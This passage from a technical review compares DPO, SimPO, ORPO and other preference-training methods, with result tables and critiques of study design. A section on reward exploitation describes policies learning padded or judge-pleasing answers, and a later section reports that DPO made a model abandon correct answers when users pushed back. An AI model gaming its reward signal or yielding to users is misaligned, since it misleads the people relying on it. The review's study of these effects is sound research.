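Using the probabilities closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call their method comparable to iterative DPO, but it still scored 4.7 points lower, which suggests that both the reward model and the new responses matter. The experiment also favours a separate reward model, because the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and real users do not. On two larger models trained with UltraFeedback, the same change raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by only 2.5 and 1.1 points over DPO.

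These results don't contradict the shuffling experiment, because the two studies varied different things. Tang and colleagues changed the freshness of the responses while holding the labels fixed, and the Pythia experiment changed only the labels.

### Fresh responses against the choice of loss

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes responses. They never updated this copy in offline DPO, updated it once every several steps in semi-online DPO, and updated it at every step in online DPO. The chat runs all used prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and the same public reward model, while the mathematics runs checked answers against known solutions.

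| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics runs) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat runs) | Arena-Hard (chat runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Generating fresh responses during training affected scores far more than changing the loss. Moving from offline to online DPO added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 4, so neither loss was clearly better. Every chat run used the same reward model, so the use of one can't explain the difference between offline and online DPO.

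Most of the benefit didn't require new weights at every step. In mathematics, refreshing the weights every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as fully online training. For chat, training was unstable at that interval, and Arena-Hard scores improved when the interval fell from 10 steps to 5.

In a newer comparison, *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with offline and online versions of three direct losses, and with four reinforcement learning methods. GPT-5.2 compared the answers with those of the SFT model. The UltraFeedback figures are length-controlled.

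| Loss | HH-RLHF, offline | HH-RLHF, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 | 81.7 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| IPO | 84.5 | 83.4 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| SimPO | 83.0 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 80.9–84.6 | | 68.5–73.3 |

Online versions did worse on HH-RLHF and better on UltraFeedback, but the difference was always less than 3 points. When the KL penalty varied, online direct losses and reinforcement learning produced nearly the same curve of reward against KL divergence. In both studies, the loss mattered little once the responses were fresh.

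The Llama and Qwen experiments differ in how much fresh responses helped, and the source of the reward model may be one reason. In the Llama runs, a strong public reward model supplied every label, so the labels could reflect outside knowledge of which new answers were good. In the Qwen setup, the reward model is trained on the same pairs that offline DPO uses, so new responses add no new human judgements. The starting model may also matter, because for HH-RLHF the Qwen model had already gone through SFT on the chosen responses, which made the recorded pairs closer to its own outputs. Tajwar and colleagues would expect fresh data to add less then.

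The studies also measure success differently. Tang and colleagues and Zhang, Zhou and Cai found clear online gains when the simulated judge that produced the labels also scored the results. Ivison and colleagues used the same preference data for both methods but scored them on ordinary benchmarks, and found a gain of 0.7 points. This smaller gain is probably the better guide for a developer with one fixed preference dataset and no outside reward model.

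*Ultra-DPO* also tests fresh responses without a separate reward model. The method adds a second term to DPO in which the policy writes new responses and scores them with its own implicit reward. With $\beta_1$ for DPO and a smaller $\beta_2$ for the KL penalty on the new responses, the extra gradient is

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big],$$

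where $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. If DPO has made a response more likely than the reference model would, the term pushes it further in the same direction. It spreads what the policy has learned from the recorded pairs to its current responses. The win rate on HH-RLHF rose to 87.8%, 3.5 points above offline DPO over three seeds. Fresh responses can therefore help even without a separate reward model, though this result comes from the method's own developers and one base model.

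In theory, no single method is always best. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both reinforcement learning and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, but can lose to reinforcement learning when only the policy is limited.

### Computing cost

Offline DPO can reuse its stored responses in every trial run, while online methods must generate new ones each time. In the Pythia experiment, three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.9 times as long as offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses. Semi-online DPO reduces this overhead because it can generate many responses in parallel while training continues, and it trains on only two responses per prompt, whereas GRPO trains on a whole group.

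Online training also takes more care. In the mathematics runs, response lengths could collapse if the reference model stayed fixed, and DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly until the team changed an optimiser setting. Results also varied more between seeds. On HH-RLHF, the standard deviation of the win rate was 0.5 points for offline DPO, 1.8 for online DPO and 3.0 for PPO, so a developer who can do only one run takes a larger risk with the online methods.

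### Exploitation of reward model errors

Training a policy against a reward model will produce answers that score higher than they should, such as padded ones, which is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. Fresh responses make this harder to control because they look less and less like the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their preference model and found that it fell as the online policy moved away from its starting point.

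In the T5 experiments, both online and offline policies improved and then got worse as KL divergence grew. He, Guo and colleagues found that offline DPO's win rate peaked and then declined while its accuracy on held-out preference pairs was still rising, so a developer who watched only that accuracy would have trained for too long. By contrast, when their online methods used a weak KL penalty, the trained policies' implicit rewards disagreed with held-out human choices more than half the time.

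When many labels are wrong, repeated rounds of training can multiply the errors. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO. With 45% flipped, offline DPO won 52% of comparisons with the starting model, about even, while iterative DPO won only 17%. The reward model in iterative DPO had learned almost nothing reliable, and each round trained the policy on that model's choices.

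The large chat gains reported by Lanchantin and colleagues also call for some caution. Answers grew longer during online training, and the team tried to limit this by choosing checkpoints with high reward relative to answer length. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model trained by online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.5 for the Llama 3.1 70B assistant. But the same training cut the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while the 70B model scores 67.2. Since its mathematics score fell by a quarter even as it overtook the much larger model on chat, the 8B model probably learned, at least in part, to write answers that judge models rate highly.

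Some remedies change the objective. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds protections against wrong labels, over-optimisation and length to online DPO, and reports its best length-controlled win rate when all three are used. Lanchantin and colleagues instead changed the mix of tasks. Their 8B model scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard after training on chat prompts and checkable mathematics problems together, compared with 35.0 and 50.4 after training on chat prompts alone. The order of training also mattered, as the score on MATH-500 fell to 33.3 when the model was trained on mathematics first and chat second.

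## Experiments that change only the loss

The choice of loss made little difference to chat scores when the responses were freshly generated. But most papers that propose a new loss test it on fixed pairs, and some report large gains. These tests keep the starting model, the pairs and the evaluation the same. The same training settings don't suit every loss, though, because a beta that works for one can stop another from learning. Tuning each loss separately compares them at their best but takes many training runs. Using the same settings for every loss takes fewer runs, but the results may then reflect the settings more than the losses.

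### SimPO's lead over DPO in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other losses from four starting points. Two were SFT checkpoints that they had trained on UltraChat, and for these they used UltraFeedback's own preference pairs. The other two were vendors' instruct models, which each wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. A ranking model then picked the best and worst answers as the preference pair. AlpacaEval 2 scores in this section are length-controlled unless noted.

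| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT checkpoint | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT checkpoint | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

Models trained with SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with DPO, but for every starting model, GPT-4 gave the two versions the same average grade on MT-Bench. Of the other seven losses, only R-DPO ever beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A Gemma 2 9B model also rose from 36th to 25th place in Chatbot Arena after SimPO training, but this compares SimPO with no further training, so it doesn't show that SimPO is better than DPO.

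The margin explains much of SimPO's lead over DPO when training starts from the Mistral SFT checkpoint, but little of it when training starts from the Mistral instruct model. Without the margin, SimPO scored 16.8 from the SFT checkpoint, 1.7 points above DPO, and 30.9 from the instruct model, 4.1 points above DPO.

SimPO was also tuned over a wider search, with 48 possible combinations of learning rate, beta and margin, compared with 12 combinations of learning rate and beta for DPO. If scores vary between runs by about 1.4 points, as they did for SimPO in another study, the best of 48 equally good runs would beat the best of 12 by only about 0.8 points, which is too little to explain SimPO's lead. A more serious possibility is that the betas tried for DPO were all too high.

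In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose a loss with no beta, margin or reference model. The loss is the typical token probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. They report gains over SimPO of 0.9 to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and write that they tuned every competing method. But all their AlpacaEval 2 scores for those methods match the 2024 figures to the decimal. They probably copied these scores, so the paper isn't a second test of SimPO's lead.

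Their tests of other skills give another reason for caution about SimPO. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, SimPO scored 31.5 when trained from the Llama SFT checkpoint, compared with 38.7 for DPO and 51.0 for SimPER. Meng and colleagues had already seen preference training lower mathematics scores, with SimPO sometimes doing worse than DPO.

### Eight losses with a wider search

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the UltraChat and UltraFeedback procedure with eight losses on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They generally tried at least six values of beta and three or four learning rates for each loss. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics pairs and scored the answers without a judge model. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

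Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO. The pointwise group consists of APO-Zero and three losses that are new here:

- ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but gives each response its own term.
- NCA raises the chosen response's log-ratio, with a counterweight that keeps it from growing without limit.
- Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each response's log-ratio to DPO's loss.

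The Qwen columns are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
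| ORPO (preference term) | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B runs, the four pairwise losses scored within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. In the 2024 runs from the Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint, the same four ranged from 12.2 for ORPO to 22.0 for SimPO. The two studies used different Llama versions and training settings, but their hyperparameter search ranges probably explain much of the difference in spread. The best betas for DPO and IPO at 8B were below the range searched in 2024. The 2024 ORPO loss also included an SFT term, which Gorbatovski and colleagues removed.

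The losses were not tuned quite equally either. SimPO was tested with only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to beta at 8B, because earlier work had already tuned it on the same data. Even so, its best score was close to those of the other pairwise losses. It led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

### Pairwise against pointwise losses

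Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks, at 8B and with Mistral 7B. A single lucky run doesn't explain the 8B result, because the gap remained when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best AlpacaEval 2 scores for each loss. The lowest pairwise average was 25.7 and the highest pointwise average was 22.8.

The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, because their preference terms use the same score and differ only in that ORPO's is pairwise, meaning it compares the two responses, while ASFT's treats each response separately. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on each chat benchmark. Two other scoring formulas from recent papers also worked better in pairwise form on mathematics. For one of them, AlphaPO, the pairwise form scored 0.2 points higher on the 7B Qwen model and 2.4 points higher on the 14B model.

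The study used a permutation test to check whether the grouping could be a coincidence. Eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the test computes the difference between the group averages for each split. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" meant nothing, the actual grouping would be no more likely than any other to give the largest difference. If it does give the largest, the p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, which is the lowest this test can produce.

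| Measure | 3B, pairwise lead | 3B, p-value | 8B, pairwise lead | 8B, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

At 3B, the groups hardly differ on the length-controlled measure or MT-Bench, but on the other two measures they are separated as completely as the test can detect. The 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard is also large relative to the scores, since no 3B model scored above 6.8.

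The four p-values at 8B are weaker evidence than p-values from four separate experiments would be, because they all come from the same trained models. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks by 2.2 points after the length correction, so longer answers may account for part of it. The Qwen results are useful because no judge model scored them. The groups overlap at 7B but not at 14B, where their averages differ by 1.5 points.

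### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap with the hypothesis that pointwise losses use up capacity by changing the overall level of a model's scores on each prompt. If so, the type of loss should matter most for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little to change the levels at all on a very hard one.

The researchers tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units. Each artificial prompt had two responses of different quality, and for half of the prompts they added the same bonus to both responses' scores. Without the bonus, all losses ranked the responses equally well. With it, pairwise losses ranked them better than pointwise losses in networks with three units, but the two types differed little in networks with one unit or more than four. Pointwise losses removed more of the bonus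 from the networks' own scores, as the explanation predicts.

The evidence from language models is thinner. Scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training at 8B, but the 3B results were mixed. On an easy task, summarising Reddit posts, the 3B models trained with each of the eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons, and the APO-Zero model did best. This fits the account, but the study has no independent measure of difficulty. Without one, almost any pattern would fit, because the gap can be small when a task is too easy or too hard. Predicting in advance the model size at which the gap closes again would be a stronger test.

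### SFT before preference training

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared ORPO's original one-stage training with their two-stage version on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback data.

| Starting point | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
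| SFT checkpoint | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

A separate SFT stage raised ORPO's score by more than 9 points, but only when the SFT term was dropped from the second stage. That term probably pulled the model back towards imitating the chosen responses, and SFT on those responses alone scored only 6.7. The same change raised ASFT's score less, from 14.5 to 16.4.

Part of ORPO's and ASFT's later success also comes from a beta parameter that the original methods lacked. In the main 8B experiment, adding and tuning beta raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

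Preference training needed little SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints on subsets ranging from 1% to 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 dialogues, then applied each loss to every checkpoint. With 5–10% of the dialogues, roughly 10,000 to 21,000, the models reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they got with the full set.

The ranking of the losses changed when SFT data were scarce. DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did best with 1–5% of the dialogues. At 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest loss with all the data. These runs reused the settings tuned for the full dataset, which may have put some losses at a disadvantage.

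The result applies to chat answers scored by AlpacaEval 2. After SFT, the model trained on 61,135 preference pairs, which could also have taught it how to answer and so made up for a short SFT stage. SFT mixtures such as Tülu 3's also teach mathematics and coding, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer could discard 90% of those examples.

### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) instead kept most settings fixed across about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on GSM8K problems, with preference pairs made from their own answers. The main score is accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, so it measures mathematics rather than chat.

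The first four columns of scores count only answers in the required format. The last column accepts the number in any format.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
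| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO was last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, while SFT fell from first place at 1.5B to last at 7B. Li concludes that small experiments don't predict which method will work best on a larger model.

The strict format rule produces part of this reversal. With lenient matching, SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B, but DPO still rises from fourth at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT still falls to last. Li argues that SimPO is especially good at formatting, because it scored 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the lenient one. But lenient matching normally takes the last number in a reply, so SimPO's model may instead have given the right answer in the right format and then kept writing.

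Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7 under the strict rule and 62.9 under the lenient one. After training, its lenient scores were 44.3 with SFT, 42.9 with DPO and 40.6 with SimPO. SFT and DPO seem to help under the strict rule but do serious harm under the lenient one.

SimPO's settings are another problem. Li writes that the comparison of DPO variants used each method's published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 for SimPO, the same as for DPO, and a margin of 0.5. Meng and colleagues used betas of 2.0 and 2.5. With a beta as low as 0.1, SimPO weights easy and hard pairs about equally, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates well.

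Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B. The best beta was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, the highest value they tried for SimPO. Li's shared setting therefore suited DPO but was far from SimPO's best. SimPO's poor results at small sizes are weak evidence of how a tuned version would do, and its first place at 7B is equally hard to interpret.

Li also trained the 7B models differently from the others, using LoRA to save memory. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Because it made little difference at 3B, Li infers that model size caused the reversal. But the 3B comparison is weak evidence because formatting failures dominate those scores.

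Random variation could explain SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B, which is only 2.0 points. Two DPO runs at 3B with different seeds differed by 4.0. A software fault had also given every run the same order of training examples, whatever its seed. Li found the fault and repeated the 1.5B comparison with three working seeds. The ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to 38.7. Li did not repeat the 7B runs.

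### Twenty variants of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5B models with 20 losses, including DPO, using five seeds for each loss. None was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, scoring 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

Several of the losses that were not significantly better than DPO could still be better by an amount that developers care about. Testing 19 losses against DPO would produce about one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 didn't pass. The paper states that the design could detect differences of 1 point with 80% power, but with five runs per loss and scores that vary by about 2 points between seeds, it would reliably detect only differences of around 7 points or more.

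It is also unclear how independent the five seeds were. According to the paper's appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss on every seed because of the same software fault. Identical runs should give identical test scores, but the reported accuracy of all 20 differs between seeds.

Li ranks the loss as the least important choice in a recipe, worth about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. That understates the study's results, since the four preference losses differed by 5.6 points at 7B. The finding that differences between methods didn't carry over to other tasks is more convincing. At 1.5B, GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points across five methods, one of them GRPO. The same models differed by only 0.5 points on harder competition mathematics and by a similar amount on tests of general reasoning.

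Changing the loss mattered most within reinforcement learning. At 1.5B parameters, standard GRPO reached 58.0%, while a version that treats each response, rather than each token, as the unit reached 39.6%. A third version failed, scoring 5.2%. Untuned settings may again be responsible.

A broader benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), covers 17 algorithms across several tasks, rewards and settings in about 3,500 runs, nearly 15 times as many as Li's study. But Li notes that the benchmark used a single model scale, so it can't show whether the methods' ranking changes with model size.

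### A newer variant tested on Olmo 3

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that a rejected response usually contains correct parts, which DPO makes less likely along with the mistakes. They give each token in the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1. Before training begins, they compare gradients to judge whether making a token less likely would work against learning the chosen response, and if so, they give that token a low weight.

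They trained Olmo 3's 7B SFT checkpoint on about 209,000 preference pairs from Olmo 3's own data. The averages below cover 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, and include no chat benchmarks.

| Training | Average | Learning rate (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 39.9 | |
| KTO | 40.3 | 1 |
| SimPO | 40.6 | 2 |
| IPO | 40.7 | 2 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 2 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 | 10 |

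The four established losses differ by only 0.7 points. GAW-PO scores 1.0 point higher than DPO, but it was trained with a learning rate five times as high, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

A second experiment is fairer, because Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the higher learning rate and varied beta. The two behaved similarly at betas of 0.02 and above. Below that, DPO collapsed while GAW-PO improved, reaching 47.8 at a beta of 0.002, higher than DPO scored at any beta. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 added 5.8 points to GAW-PO's score, several times its original lead over DPO.

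Much of this stability doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 still produced an average of 45.7. Choosing the weights by gradient raised the average by 2.1 points, and more than half of that gain came from a single coding test.

Uniform weights probably help because they discourage the model from making both responses less probable. In the earlier worked pair, log-ratios of +4 and −2 give DPO the same gap as −4 and −10. Multiplying the rejected log-ratio by 0.489 makes the gap 5.0 in the first case and only 0.9 in the second, so the loss is lower in the first case. This loss is no longer purely pairwise, because adding the same amount to both log-ratios changes it. The result therefore limits how far the advantage of pairwise losses can be generalised, at least when the learning rate is high and beta is low.

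### Where the studies agree and conflict

The comparison of SimPO with DPO appears in all four of the main studies.

| Study | Model | Measure | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +3.8 to +6.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | Mathematics | −1.3 |
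| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K, strict | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, strict | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, lenient | −4.0 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | 11 benchmarks | −0.4 |

The largest differences between SimPO and DPO, in either direction, come from studies whose settings probably handicapped one of them. When settings are searched widely for both, the difference is about a point, and which loss scores higher varies. In the wide search by Geng and colleagues, SimPO also finished about a point behind DPO. SimPO may have a real advantage on some chat benchmarks, but a developer who already has a well-tuned DPO run has little reason to expect a gain of several points from switching.

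The studies conflict on whether pointwise losses are worse. In Li's runs, KTO beat DPO by 2.1 points at 1.5B but lost to it by 3.6 at 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO. SimPER is also pointwise by their definition, yet Xiao and colleagues report that it beat every pairwise loss they compared it with on AlpacaEval 2. The results for those pairwise losses seem to come from the older paper, so the gap may reflect different training settings. Comparisons such as ORPO against ASFT are better evidence because they keep the score fixed and change only the pairing. They favour pairwise losses for ordinary offline training at 7B to 14B.

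Their results also differ on how much model size changes the ranking. Li reports a reversal of many points, whereas DPO and SimPO switch places by only a narrow margin between the 3B and 8B Llama models. In the tuned runs, the clearest effect of size is on the gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups, which grows from half a point at 3B to 5 points at 8B on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who compares losses on a 3B model to save money could therefore miss a difference that matters at 8B.

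## Experiments that vary several choices and measure values and conduct

Most experiments so far scored models on tasks with right answers, or on how often a judge liked their replies. These scores can stay level while a model changes how it treats users. In Olmo 3's DPO stage, the 7B model's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU rose from 56.3% to 57.5%. But Blank and colleagues found that when a user disputed a correct answer, the model abandoned it 31.6% of the time after DPO, compared with 12.5% before. MMLU scores can't reveal this change because the model's answers are never disputed during the test.

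Averages can also hide opposite shifts. If a model supports one policy more often and another less often, its average support may not change. Benchmarks with an answer key leave out questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether to restrict immigration.

The studies below measure models' values and conduct directly. Several vary the base model, the data and the training method together, which can show whether the effect of one choice depends on the others. The tests are narrow, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

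### Honesty and kindness in eight training runs

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, measured how training changes the way a model balances honesty and kindness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with DPO or PPO, in all eight combinations. In the test, someone asks a speaker for an opinion of their cake, poem or presentation. The prompt states the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks a reply from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

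To interpret the choices, they fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It starts with a simple speaker, who gives each phrase $u$ the score

$$\phi\log P(s\mid u)+(1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid u].$$

The first term measures how well a literal-minded listener could work out the true rating $s$. The second is the rating the listener would expect, which represents how pleasant the phrase is to hear. Suppose "terrible" suggests one star with 80% probability and 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" makes one to four stars equally likely. For a one-star cake, the simple speaker prefers "terrible" if $\phi$ is above about 0.53 and "not amazing" if it is lower.

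People also care about how honest or kind they seem. The full model therefore adds a second speaker, who weighs three goals:

$$U=\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}\log P_1(s\mid u)+\omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_1[s\mid u]+\omega_{\mathrm{pre}}\log P_1(\phi\mid u).$$

The subscript 1 refers to a listener who assumes that the simple speaker chose the phrase. The weights are for being informative, being kind and projecting a balance between the two, and $\phi$ is now the balance the speaker wants to project. In the original study, $\phi$ was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind.

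The starting model had the most consistent effect on the three weights. Qwen put more weight on information and less on projecting a balance than Llama did, with both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback moved both models towards information and HH-RLHF moved them towards kindness, but neither dataset made the two models alike. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training.

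DPO and PPO led to similar weights but quite different values of $\phi$. With PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset settled at about 0.7, which nearly removed the difference between the starting models. With DPO, Qwen approached 1 on both datasets while Llama stayed lower.

Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the dataset or method. But they can't attribute the difference between their two starting models to pretraining, because vendors had already aligned both as assistants. Their design also limited the dataset's influence. All the PPO runs used the same public reward model, which its developers had trained partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so changing the dataset changed the prompts and SFT examples but not the reward. Each method also made only one pass over the data.

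### SFT data and a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained models and tracked their stances throughout training. They selected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular checkpoints, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

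The first stage was SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, and this probability was close to its peak after 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. The models were copying the stances in their data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The developers of these datasets had not intended to teach political views.

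In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the models learned was to decline to answer. That may not change a model's internal partisan structure. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the pretrained and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and argues that alignment training left this structure intact.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They conclude that it caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback don't fit that description. The table shows how much the probability of each stance changed.

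| Method | Stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO | Oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DPO | Support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| DPO | Oppose | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
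| SimPO | Oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. The paper presents the 0.15 shift on immigration from SFT on Alpaca as evidence that SFT sets values, but SimPO caused a larger shift of 0.18 on the same topic. The paper describes DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two methods, but SimPO caused the most on two of these three topics. The figures support the weaker conclusion that standard preference data moves stances less than the most influential SFT data does.

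Neutrality fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback's judge may have rated answers above refusals, in which case preference training undid some of the effect of training on WildChat. The stances in the data probably had less influence, since the chosen and rejected responses in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs express nearly the same stance.

### Pairs built to differ in stance

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the data or the methods limited the change. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as chosen, and the other marked the opposing ones. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the chosen stance across the 11 topics.

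| Starting model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
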